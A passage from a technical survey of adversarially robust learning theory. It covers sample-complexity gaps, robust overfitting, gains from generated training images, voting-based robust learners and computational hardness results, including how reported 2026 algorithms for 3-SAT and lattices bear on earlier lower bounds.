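Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied data that form two overlapping clouds. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has n entries:

x = yμ + noise

The vector μ is the centre of the positive class. Its Euclidean length is √n, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise in each entry is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to n^(1/4).

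Suppose n = 10,000 and σ = 5, with every entry of μ equal to 1 or −1. Each entry of x is only a weak predictor of the label, but a classifier that combines them all can be very accurate. Suppose we train a linear classifier on one example (x₁, y₁) by setting its weights to w = y₁x₁. On a new example the margin y(w·x) averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier typically gets fewer than one new example in 10,000 wrong.

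An adversary can now change each entry by up to ε = 0.25. As in any linear classifier, the worst such change lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The entries of w have an average size of about 4.07, mostly because of noise, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700 and the margin drops by about 10,200. This cancels the average margin, so the classifier fails on about half of all examples.

More examples help because averaging reduces the noise in w. With three examples, ‖w‖₁ falls to about 24,400 and the robust error to about 0.5%. In general, m examples leave noise of size σ/√m in each weight, which gives the adversary a gain of roughly 0.8εσn/√m. m must exceed about 0.64ε²σ² to keep this gain below the average margin of n. Since σ² grows like √n, the required number of examples does too. With 100 million inputs and σ = 50, one example is still enough for standard accuracy, but reaching 1% robust error this way takes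 roughly 120.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth. If μ is random and m is below a constant times ε²√n / log n, every learner has an expected robust error close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. The proof uses a single perturbation for each class. Let v be the best estimate of μ from the training data. The adversary subtracts v from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. Given only the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on the origin. This is possible whenever no entry of v is larger than ε in absolute value. A typical entry has size √(m/(σ² + m)), which is small when there are few examples. The logarithm appears in the bound because the largest of n random entries is about √(2 ln n) times the typical size.

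The gap depends on the kind of data, though. In a second model, each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes every perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

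Their experiments with adversarial training show the same contrast. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was about 90%, close to robust training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network classified attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, increasing the training set size stopped improving standard accuracy well before it stopped improving robust accuracy.

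### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that large adversarially trained networks get worse on test data when training continues, which seldom happens with standard training. They named the effect robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

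The table gives robust accuracy at the best epoch and averaged over the last five. The L∞ radius is 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet), and the Euclidean radius is 128/255 (76/255 for ImageNet).

| Dataset | L∞, best | L∞, final | Euclidean, best | Euclidean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
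| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

(The final L∞ figure for ImageNet is unstable, with a reported spread of about nine points.)

Plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch, reached 56.8% robust accuracy. This was about the same as the published 56.6% for TRADES, which at the time looked like a substantial improvement on plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. They picked the best epoch by its test accuracy, which slightly inflates the best figures.

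They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules, penalties on large weights and two kinds of image augmentation, and none did better than stopping early. Changing the size of the network didn't remove the problem either. Only a method that added unlabelled images beat early stopping, and it did so only at some epochs, as its results were erratic from one epoch to the next.

Robust overfitting could mean that 50,000 images are too few, or that adversarial training makes poor use of them. Experiments with extra images help distinguish these explanations.

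### More images without more labels

The extra images don't need labels. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the classifier built from a single labelled example is almost always right on unaltered inputs, so it can label the other examples needed for robust training. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that with this procedure, called self-training, robust learning in the Gaussian model needs more inputs than standard learning but no more labels.

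Unlabelled data also helps on photographs. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 improved on the best earlier robust accuracy by more than five percentage points. On SVHN, the gain from unlabelled extra images was within one percentage point of the gain from labelled ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled ones. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, Carmon and colleagues' network has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' network, which used no extra images.

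Researchers have since replaced collected images with ones generated by diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, describe this as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. The table shows results they compiled for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

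| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | Wide ResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

Some of the gain comes from changes to the networks and the length of training. But the first million images added eight points with a slightly shallower network, and doubling the training time on those images added only 0.6. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network used 300 million generated images to reach 73.71%, and still ranks first on RobustBench. The 75.28% model in Bunzel's comparison is a modified version of that network. RobustBench ranks the modified version second because an attack adapted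 to the modification cut its accuracy to 73.10%.

Generated images also help on harder datasets, but less. With four million of them, Huang and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of one ImageNet network from 49.4% to 54.3% and of another from 51.6% to 54.9%, at a radius of 4/255. On CIFAR-100, the best model on RobustBench used 50 million generated images and has 42.66% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images.

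The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues found that with their better generators, the ideal number of images grew roughly as the square root of the computation. With their least realistic generator, it grew only as the 0.27 power, so extra computation was best used mostly for a larger network.

The diffusion models in the table learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs, so these results don't prove that robust learning needs far more data. Generating 50 million images from such a model adds no information about the world that the photographs lacked, although the model's design does add assumptions about what images look like. The Gaussian lower bound applies to every learner, including one that first builds a generator, so generated data can't get around a limit of that kind. The rise from 55% to 71% therefore suggests that much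 of the earlier shortfall on CIFAR-10 came from how adversarial training used its images.

Results from Huang and colleagues' own method support the same conclusion. The method trains the classifier both to resist attacks and to match the internal features of a diffusion model. Without generated images, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.27% to 57.71%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 20 million generated images, the gain in accuracy under AutoAttack shrank to about half a percentage point.

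### Proper and improper learners

Learning theorists study how many examples are enough for every possible data distribution. The number depends on how flexible the classifiers are. The VC dimension of a hypothesis class, written d here, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "positive if x is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot make the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative.

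In the realisable case, where some classifier in the class makes no errors, standard learning needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε′ to reach an error of ε′. In the agnostic case, where there may be no perfect classifier, it needs a number proportional to d/ε′² to come within ε′ of the lowest error in the class. Both cases need somewhat more examples if the learner must succeed with very high probability. Choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors comes close to these rates.

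A proper learner always returns a member of the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of several members. RERM and ordinary adversarial training are both proper, the latter in the sense that it returns one network of the chosen design.

The distinction between proper and improper learning matters much more for robust learning than for standard learning. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that no proper learner can robustly learn a certain class of VC dimension 1, however many examples it has. The smallest case of their construction uses three positive inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each set contains a chosen altered input, zᵢ. The class has three classifiers, and classifier i labels everything positive except zᵢ. All three label the unaltered inputs correctly, but classifier i makes a robust error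 on xᵢ.

Suppose the data consist of two of the three inputs in equal proportion, and the learner sees one example, x₁. Classifiers 2 and 3 both have no robust errors on it. One of them is perfect and the other fails on half of the data, but the training set does not show which. A proper learner has to guess, so its expected robust error is at least 1/4. A majority vote of all three classifiers is always right, because only one of them mislabels any given zᵢ.

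A second example would probably resolve this case, but the construction extends to larger samples. With 3m inputs, classifiers that each fail on m of them, and data drawn from the other 2m, a learner that sees m examples faces the same problem. Its robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Combining these classes for every m gives a single class, still of VC dimension 1, on which proper learners fail at any sample size.

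This complete failure can't happen with digital images, because each has a finite number of allowed perturbations. Montasser notes that if that number is at most k, one RERM needs roughly d log k / ε′ examples. But log k can be very large. At a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, so k can be as large as 17^3072, which has a natural logarithm of about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues' construction shows that proper learners sometimes need a factor of log k.

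For improper learners, Montasser and colleagues gave a method that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation set. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs d·d*/ε′ examples. Here d* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers such that every possible combination of their answers occurs at some point. It is about d for linear classifiers, but can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1. For d = 5 that is 63, so the bound is up to 63 times the standard one. For seven years nobody knew whether robust learning needed this exponential factor.

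### Voting removes the extra sample cost

Robust learning does not need more data in the realisable case. In August 2026, Montasser proved that a number of examples proportional to d/ε′ is enough in this case for a robust error of ε′, whatever the perturbation set. The algorithm is a version of bagging, an old method that trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

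1. Pick a random number t between m/4 and m − 1, and keep only the first t examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, allowing repeats.
3. Run RERM on the draw.
4. Do steps 1 to 3 about d* times in all, up to a constant factor, and return the majority vote.

Voting works because the classifiers tend to make different mistakes. As in the example with three inputs, a single RERM may have a weak point near most new examples. To fool the vote, the adversary needs one altered input that at least half of the classifiers get wrong, and Montasser shows that few examples have such an input.

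Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate independently a month later. They also matched the standard agnostic rate of d/ε′², whereas Montasser's agnostic bound has extra logarithmic factors. The exact form of their method, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the training set and takes a majority vote of all 2^m classifiers. In the agnostic case a simple majority is too crude, so the learner uses held-out examples to choose what share of the votes a positive answer requires.

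Standard learning is a special case of robust learning, so the known lower bounds for standard learning also apply to robust learning. Neither rate can therefore be improved by more than a constant factor.

### Why the vote makes at most 60d errors

In their proof for the realisable case, Hanneke and Shaeiri start with m examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. For each example i, they build the vote from the other m − 1 examples and check whether it makes a robust error on example i. They prove that the number of examples on which it does, q, is at most 60d, regardless of m.

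For each of these q examples, we fix one altered input zᵢ that the vote gets wrong. We then count subsets of the full training set in two ways.

1. Half of all 2^m subsets leave out example i, and these are exactly the subsets behind the vote that failed on it. At least half of their classifiers must be wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ.
2. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q altered inputs. None can be wrong at more than q. For the average to reach q/4, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more.
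3. Record for each classifier which of the q altered inputs it gets wrong. In principle there are 2^q such patterns. But a standard result, the Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma, limits a class of VC dimension d to at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718.
4. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
5. RERM makes no robust errors on the examples it trains on. If its classifier is wrong at zᵢ, the subset can't have contained example i. Every subset that gives this pattern must leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m − q/5) such subsets.

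Steps 4 and 5 together give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so q can't be large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 2^12 = 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, which is a contradiction. The same happens for every d once q reaches 60d.

If the m examples are random draws from one distribution, they are interchangeable, so a vote built from m − 1 of them makes a robust error on a new example with probability at most 60d/m. With d = 5, about 30,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. For a bound that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri build votes from initial segments of the data, each of a different length, and take the majority of those votes.

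The proof uses the perturbation set only in step 5, and the set's size doesn't matter. The proof requires only that RERM correctly classifies every allowed perturbation of the examples it is given.

### The number of robust minimisers

Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection gives almost the same vote. In both papers, the selection must contain roughly d* subsets, so the number of RERM calls, rather than the number of examples, depends on the dual VC dimension.

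Montasser proved that some classes require many calls to a robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM). For every d, there are classes of VC dimension d on which a learner that makes fewer than 2^(d+1) − 1 calls to RERM (63 for d = 5) can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many training examples it has. In standard learning, a majority vote over three ordinary empirical risk minimisers is enough to reach the optimal rate.

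The case d = 1 shows how the lower bound works. It takes at least three calls, so suppose the learner makes two and gets back classifiers f₁ and f₂. The class is built so that there are two inputs, a and b, on which the returned classifiers can't help:

| Classifier | Answer on a | Answer on b |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| Every classifier not returned | +1 | −1 |

The class is so large that the perfectly robust classifier is almost certainly not among those returned. The learner therefore needs to answer +1 on a and −1 on b. But f₁ and f₂ each give the two inputs the same label, and by construction the learner cannot tell which input is a. Whatever it answers, it is wrong about half the time. With a larger d, the same argument works against any 2^(d+1) − 2 classifiers.

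In practice, each call would be a full adversarial training run. By the earlier count for PGD-10, a run takes about 7.7 times the computation of standard training, so 63 runs would take about 485 times as much. Prediction would take 63 forward passes instead of one. The runs are independent and can be done in parallel, which was not true of the 2019 method. For many natural classes, the number of calls is far smaller than the worst case. The dual VC dimension of linear classifiers is about d, and for some neural networks it grows only as a power of d.

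### How the results fit together

The Gaussian gap is compatible with the new theorems. Schmidt and colleagues studied one family of distributions, on which standard learning is extremely easy, while the 2026 theorems concern the number of examples that is enough for every distribution. For standard learning, that number is already high. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has a VC dimension of about 10,000, so the worst-case requirement for 1% error is on the order of a million examples. On the Gaussian data, standard learning needs one example and robust learning needs three. Robustness can multiply the number of examples needed on an easy distribution, but the total can't exceed a constant times the worst case for standard learning.

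Requiring robustness can even lower the number of examples needed. Montasser and colleagues give the extreme example of an adversary who can turn any input into any other. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer can then be robust. If one of the two possible answers is always right, a single example is enough to identify it, even if the hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension, which would make standard learning impossible in the worst case.

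The theorems don't establish how many examples are enough for image networks. The VC dimension of a large network generally grows with its number of weights, which is in the tens of millions. With 50,000 training images, a bound of 60d/m is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The experiments are better evidence here, and they show that adversarial training in practice improves a great deal with more images, and that much of the improvement doesn't require new real images.

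The theorems give a reason to suspect that poor robust generalisation comes from the learning algorithm as well as from too little data. Adversarial training returns a single network, and theory shows that a single robust minimiser can fail where a vote over several succeeds with the same examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether such votes would reduce robust overfitting. The answer isn't obvious, because their proof relies on minimisers that make no robust errors on their training data, while a network trained with PGD may still misclassify perturbations of its training data that PGD didn't find. The sample bounds also assume RERM can be carried out and don't count the computation it requires.

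## Whether robust learning is computationally harder for every algorithm

Bagging makes robust learning possible with few examples, but it requires running RERM. The NP-completeness of verification doesn't establish whether RERM is feasible, because it concerns attacks on a network that has already been trained. Attacks may be easy to find in a task even if no feasible amount of computation produces a robust classifier. Theorists usually call a computation feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

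### Four possible explanations

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classification algorithms were vulnerable to adversarial examples:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
3. There is enough data, but finding the classifier takes an infeasible amount of computation.
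4. An efficient algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

People recognise slightly altered photographs with few errors, which is evidence against the first explanation for images. Bubeck and colleagues provided evidence against the second by proving that, if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited computing time can find one nearly as good from a number of examples proportional to log N. Even for 2^100 candidates, log N is only about 69. Later work added a case in which robust classifiers exist but all take too long to run.

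### Learning from averages

Their main result shows that the third explanation is possible, at least for statistical-query (SQ) algorithms. An SQ algorithm learns about the data only through averages, not individual examples. It chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution to within τ. Answering T queries from a dataset takes about T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries at a precision of 0.01 take about 10 million examples.

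Gradient training fits this model, because the gradient of the loss is an average over examples. Adversarial training fits it too, since the perturbation of each example depends only on that example and the current weights.

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a d-dimensional classification task that a simple linear classifier can solve and an algorithm can learn in polynomial time. A polynomial number of examples also contains enough information to find a classifier that is robust at a large Euclidean radius. But a statistical query (SQ) algorithm needs exponentially many queries in d to find one that is robust at even a tiny radius. This holds even if the answers to those queries are exponentially precise.

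The construction hides the robust signal in a few randomly chosen directions. In a simplified version with one hidden direction, one class takes the values −1 and 1 along that direction with equal probability, and the other takes −√2, 0 and √2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Values from different classes are always at least 0.41 apart, so a classifier that uses this direction can withstand shifts of up to 0.2. Yet both classes have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, the same as standard Gaussian noise. If every other direction contains such noise, then all means, correlations and third-order averages are the same for both classes, and an algorithm that measures only these cannot find the hidden direction. Fourth-order averages would reveal it, so the full construction matches many more moments.

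The theorem rests on no unproved assumption, but it does not cover algorithms that use individual examples. Suppose each label is 1 if a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Averages over the examples reveal almost nothing about the subset, but each example gives a linear equation, and with slightly more examples than bits, Gaussian elimination finds the subset quickly. Bubeck and colleagues wrote that the only exponentially hard SQ problems with known polynomial-time algorithms involve linear equations over finite fields. Their task uses real numbers, so they believe it is hard for every algorithm, but they could not prove it.

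### A label bit and a secret key

Results based on cryptography cover every efficient algorithm but depend on an unproved assumption. Bubeck and colleagues published the earliest of these in a follow-up paper, which assumed that factoring large numbers is hard. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) pointed out that the robust classifier for that paper's task is fast only if the adversary changes a small, fixed number of bits, because it tries every way of undoing the changes. For five changes to a 1,000-bit input, there are about 8 trillion ways.

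Their own construction tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. It uses a pseudorandom function F, which is quick to compute with a secret key but looks like coin tosses to any efficient algorithm without the key. It also uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can recover a message after someone has altered part of it.

In a toy version, x has two bits, and F(00) = 1, F(01) = 0, F(10) = 1 and F(11) = 1. The code repeats each bit three times. The steps below create one example of each class.

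1. Draw x at random, for instance 01, for which F(x) = 0.
2. For class 0, append F(x), which gives 010. For class 1, append the opposite bit, which gives 011.
3. Encode the result as 000 111 000 or 000 111 111.
4. Put the class label in front, which gives 0 000 111 000 or 1 000 111 111.

Standard learning is trivial, because the first bit always equals the label. An adversary who can change any one bit can flip the first and make that rule wrong every time. Someone with the key can ignore the first bit, decode the rest by majority and compare the last bit of the message with F(x). This classifier is fast, and it is perfectly robust because a single change cannot alter any of the majorities.

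Without the key, a learner has to predict F. In the toy version, it would soon see all four values of x and could memorise the answers. A 100-bit x has about 10^30 possible values, so a billion training examples would almost never include the x of a new test example. Once the adversary sets every first bit to 0, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

The difficulty in this task is all in the outer minimisation. The inner maximisation is trivial against a classifier that reads the label bit, since the attack only has to flip that bit. With a 100-bit key, each training example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so 120 examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right one. RERM would therefore solve the task if anyone could carry it out, but trying all 2^100 keys at a billion per second would take about 4 × 10^13 years.

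Degwekar and colleagues also give a version in which robust classifiers exist but all of them are slow. It replaces F with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute much better than by guessing, and it needs no cryptographic assumption.

In another version, the learner must distinguish the codewords of a random linear code from the same codewords with every bit flipped. This is easy until an adversary adds noise, when it becomes as hard as learning parity with noise (LPN), the problem of distinguishing answers to random linear equations, some of them wrong, from random bits. Learning with errors (LWE), a related problem that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number, gives a similar task. In the LPN version, the fast robust classifier tolerates changes to only about √m of the m bits. On the other hand, a learner can easily learn to generate new examples of both classes and still be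 unable to classify them robustly.

### The cryptographic assumptions in late 2026

The construction with the label bit works if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Breaking one particular cipher would not refute the assumption, because the construction can use any one-way function.

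The subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT found in October 2026 does not refute it either, since subexponential time can still be far longer than polynomial time. The algorithm may not even speed up a search for a key, because a 3-SAT formula for the search needs extra variables for the intermediate steps of the computation and so usually has many more variables than the key has bits.

The LWE assumption has had more scrutiny. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm for some parameter ranges, but its running time is well above polynomial. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, which are structured lattices used in current encryption standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic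 found no better attack by ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other findings in the release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Degwekar and colleagues use an unstructured random matrix, so their assumption still stands.

The matter may not be settled yet. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have found further weaknesses, separate from those in the published papers. As of 5 December, there was no public record of anyone breaking encryption in use.

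### Are such tasks artificial?

One objection is that photographs don't come with their label in one pixel and an encrypted copy of it in the others. Degwekar and colleagues make this objection more precise by proving a converse. If a task has a fast robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, then the task can be used to construct a one-way function.

The proof applies the adversary to examples of both classes. A robust classifier can tell the two sets of altered examples apart, so their distributions must be very different. But no efficient algorithm can distinguish the distributions given only samples, because such an algorithm could serve as a robust learner. A known theorem turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function. If the task has certain further properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising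 if classifying photographs yielded cryptography in this way, so for natural tasks they lean towards the fourth explanation, that an efficient algorithm exists and nobody has found it yet.

Current results on images also look unlike the cryptographic tasks. The best CIFAR-10 models classify most attacked images correctly, while guessing would be right on 10% of them. In the task with the secret key, no efficient learner can do better than guessing.

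But the converse covers only a strong form of hardness, in which one fixed, efficient adversary defeats every efficient learner. Attacks on image networks use the gradients of the network being attacked, and a task that is hard only under such tailored attacks need not yield a one-way function. A polynomial-time algorithm can also be too slow to use. If its running time grew as the tenth power of the number of inputs, it would take about 10^35 steps on a CIFAR-10 image. The converse therefore gives a reason to doubt that image classification contains hidden cryptography, but it doesn't show that robust training can be made fast enough to be practical.

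### Linear classifiers

Natural hypothesis classes avoid the charge of artificiality. The most studied is the class of halfspaces, another name for linear classifiers. If some halfspace makes no robust errors on the training data, an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. For an L∞ radius ε, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the weights must satisfy

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1

for every example. (Any positive number would do on the right, because the weights can be rescaled.) Writing each weight as the difference of two non-negative numbers and replacing ‖w‖₁ with their total turns this into a linear program. For CIFAR-10 images with two labels, it has 6,144 unknowns and one constraint per training image, plus the condition that the unknowns are not negative.

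Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) note in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* that polynomial-time algorithms exist for a broad range of perturbation sets, including balls in other norms. They also exist for random classification noise, in which each label has the same chance of being wrong.

Arbitrary noise makes the problem intractable. The learner then has to find the halfspace with the fewest robust errors without knowing which examples to give up on. But this difficulty is not specific to robust learning, because there is strong evidence that standard learning of halfspaces with arbitrary noise is intractable too. Robustness can even remove some of the difficulty when ε is large, if the learner is compared only with halfspaces that stay correct at radius ε.

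Degree-2 threshold functions, which predict the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, show a clearer gap. Standard learning without noise is easy, because the products of pairs of inputs can serve as extra inputs to a linear classifier. With 100 inputs, there are 5,151 coefficients to find, again by linear programming. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that robust proper learning of the same class is computationally hard, even without noise, though an improper learner could avoid this hardness result. In the robust problem, the linear formula for the worst perturbation no longer applies, and the learner has to control the lowest value of a quadratic over each perturbation set.

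### L∞ against Euclidean perturbations

To make the problem tractable with arbitrary noise, Diakonikolas and colleagues relaxed the goal. The learner may make slightly more robust errors than the best halfspace, for instance 10% more, and its errors are measured at a slightly smaller perturbation radius than the halfspace's. Their algorithm uses an online learner, which processes examples one at a time and makes at most M mistakes if some halfspace fits them all robustly.

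1. Start with an empty list.
2. Fit a halfspace to the list with the online learner.
3. Pick at random a training example on which this halfspace makes a robust error, and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to M times.
5. Start again from step 1 many times, and keep the best halfspace found.

If the current halfspace makes over 10% more errors than the best one, at least one in eleven of its errors is on an example that the best halfspace gets right. A run that happens to pick only such examples must reach a good halfspace within M picks. The probability of such a run is at least about 1/11^M, so roughly 11^M runs are enough.

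The running time depends on the norm because the norm determines M. If input vectors are scaled to a length of at most 1 in the relevant norm, M is proportional to 1/ε² for Euclidean perturbations and to (log d)/ε² for L∞ perturbations, where d is the number of coordinates. The Euclidean running time is therefore 2^(O(1/ε²)) times a polynomial in d, while the L∞ running time is d^(O(1/ε²)). Ignoring the constants in the exponents, ε = 0.5 gives a factor of 2^4 = 16 in the Euclidean case and, with 3,072 coordinates, 3,072^4, or about 9 × 10^13, in the L∞ case.

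Assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis (Gap-ETH), Diakonikolas and colleagues then proved that no proper learner could do much better for L∞. When errors count at very nearly the full radius, no proper learner within a factor of 1.5 of the lowest error could reduce the exponent of d to o(1/ε²), a quantity that becomes negligible next to 1/ε² as ε shrinks. The Euclidean algorithm has a fixed power of d, so L∞ perturbations would be provably harder.

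### The refuted hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Gap-ETH is the same conjecture for the easier problem of distinguishing formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every assignment violates at least some fixed share of the clauses. Any algorithm for 3-SAT also solves this easier problem, so if ETH is false, Gap-ETH is too.

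In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two theorists, gives the running time of the new algorithm as

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The factor log log n / √(log n) goes to zero, which is all a refutation needs, but it does so extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant, it is 0.66 when n = 2^100 and 0.13 when n = 2^10,000. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion independently. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

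The implication that Diakonikolas and colleagues proved is still correct, but it no longer gives a lower bound because its premise is false. The refutation does not provide a faster L∞ learner either, and according to the blog post, a statement that ETH implied may still be true. It is therefore an open question again whether L∞ perturbations are harder than Euclidean ones for proper learners. The algorithms described above remain valid.

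An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019), has the same problem. It studied the Euclidean case, where the learner competes with the best halfspace that keeps a distance ε from the examples. The table lists the main hardness results from the two papers and an older result that the 2019 paper cites. All of them concern proper learners and arbitrary noise.

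| What proper learners cannot do | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Match the lowest error in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and the inverse of the allowed excess error | P ≠ NP | open |
| Match the lowest error in polynomial time with an exponent that does not depend on ε | no comparably fast algorithm for finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph | open |
| Come within certain slowly growing factors of the lowest error in polynomial time | NP ≠ RP (RP is a randomised version of P) | open |
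| Come within a constant factor in much less than 2^(1/ε²) time, Euclidean | randomised ETH | false |
| Reduce the exponent of d to o(1/ε²), L∞ | Gap-ETH | false |

The 2019 bound looks easier to repair. Its proof turns a formula with n variables into a learning problem with ε proportional to 1/√n, so 1/ε² is proportional to n. According to the proof sketch, a learner that took 2^((1/ε)^1.99) steps would solve the gap version of 3-SAT in about 2^(n^0.995) steps. Assuming that no algorithm solves the gap version in 2^(n^0.999) steps is enough to rule out such a learner. For large n the new algorithm is slower than that, so it does not contradict this weaker assumption. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) suggests replacing ETH with a similar assumption, that for some c below 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

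The L∞ bound cannot be repaired as easily, because its proof must rule out every exponent that grows more slowly than 1/ε². This requires the hypothesis that the gap problem has no subexponential algorithm, but the new algorithm solves that problem in subexponential time.

The refutation does not speed up the verification of neural networks or the training of robust ones on today's computers. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's choice of parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Every input that fits in a computer's memory is smaller than that.

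### Building robust learners from ordinary ones

A 2020 result limits how much of the difficulty can come from robustness itself. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed how to turn any ordinary learner for a hypothesis class into a robust one. Their method lists every allowed perturbation of every training example under its original label, then applies boosting. Boosting calls the ordinary learner repeatedly, gives more weight to the items that earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines the classifiers by vote. The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per example, and Montasser et al. proved that this dependence is unavoidable.

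This is consistent with the hardness of the task built from a label bit and a secret key. The damaging attack there only chooses between two values of the first bit, so the list would be short and boosting fast. But the reduction requires an ordinary learner that works for every data distribution, and the rule "read the first bit" fails on the list, where half of the items have the wrong first bit. An ordinary learner that succeeded on the list would have to predict F, which is infeasible. So when the perturbations are few enough to list, robust learning of a class is intractable only if standard learning of that class is already intractable for some distribution.

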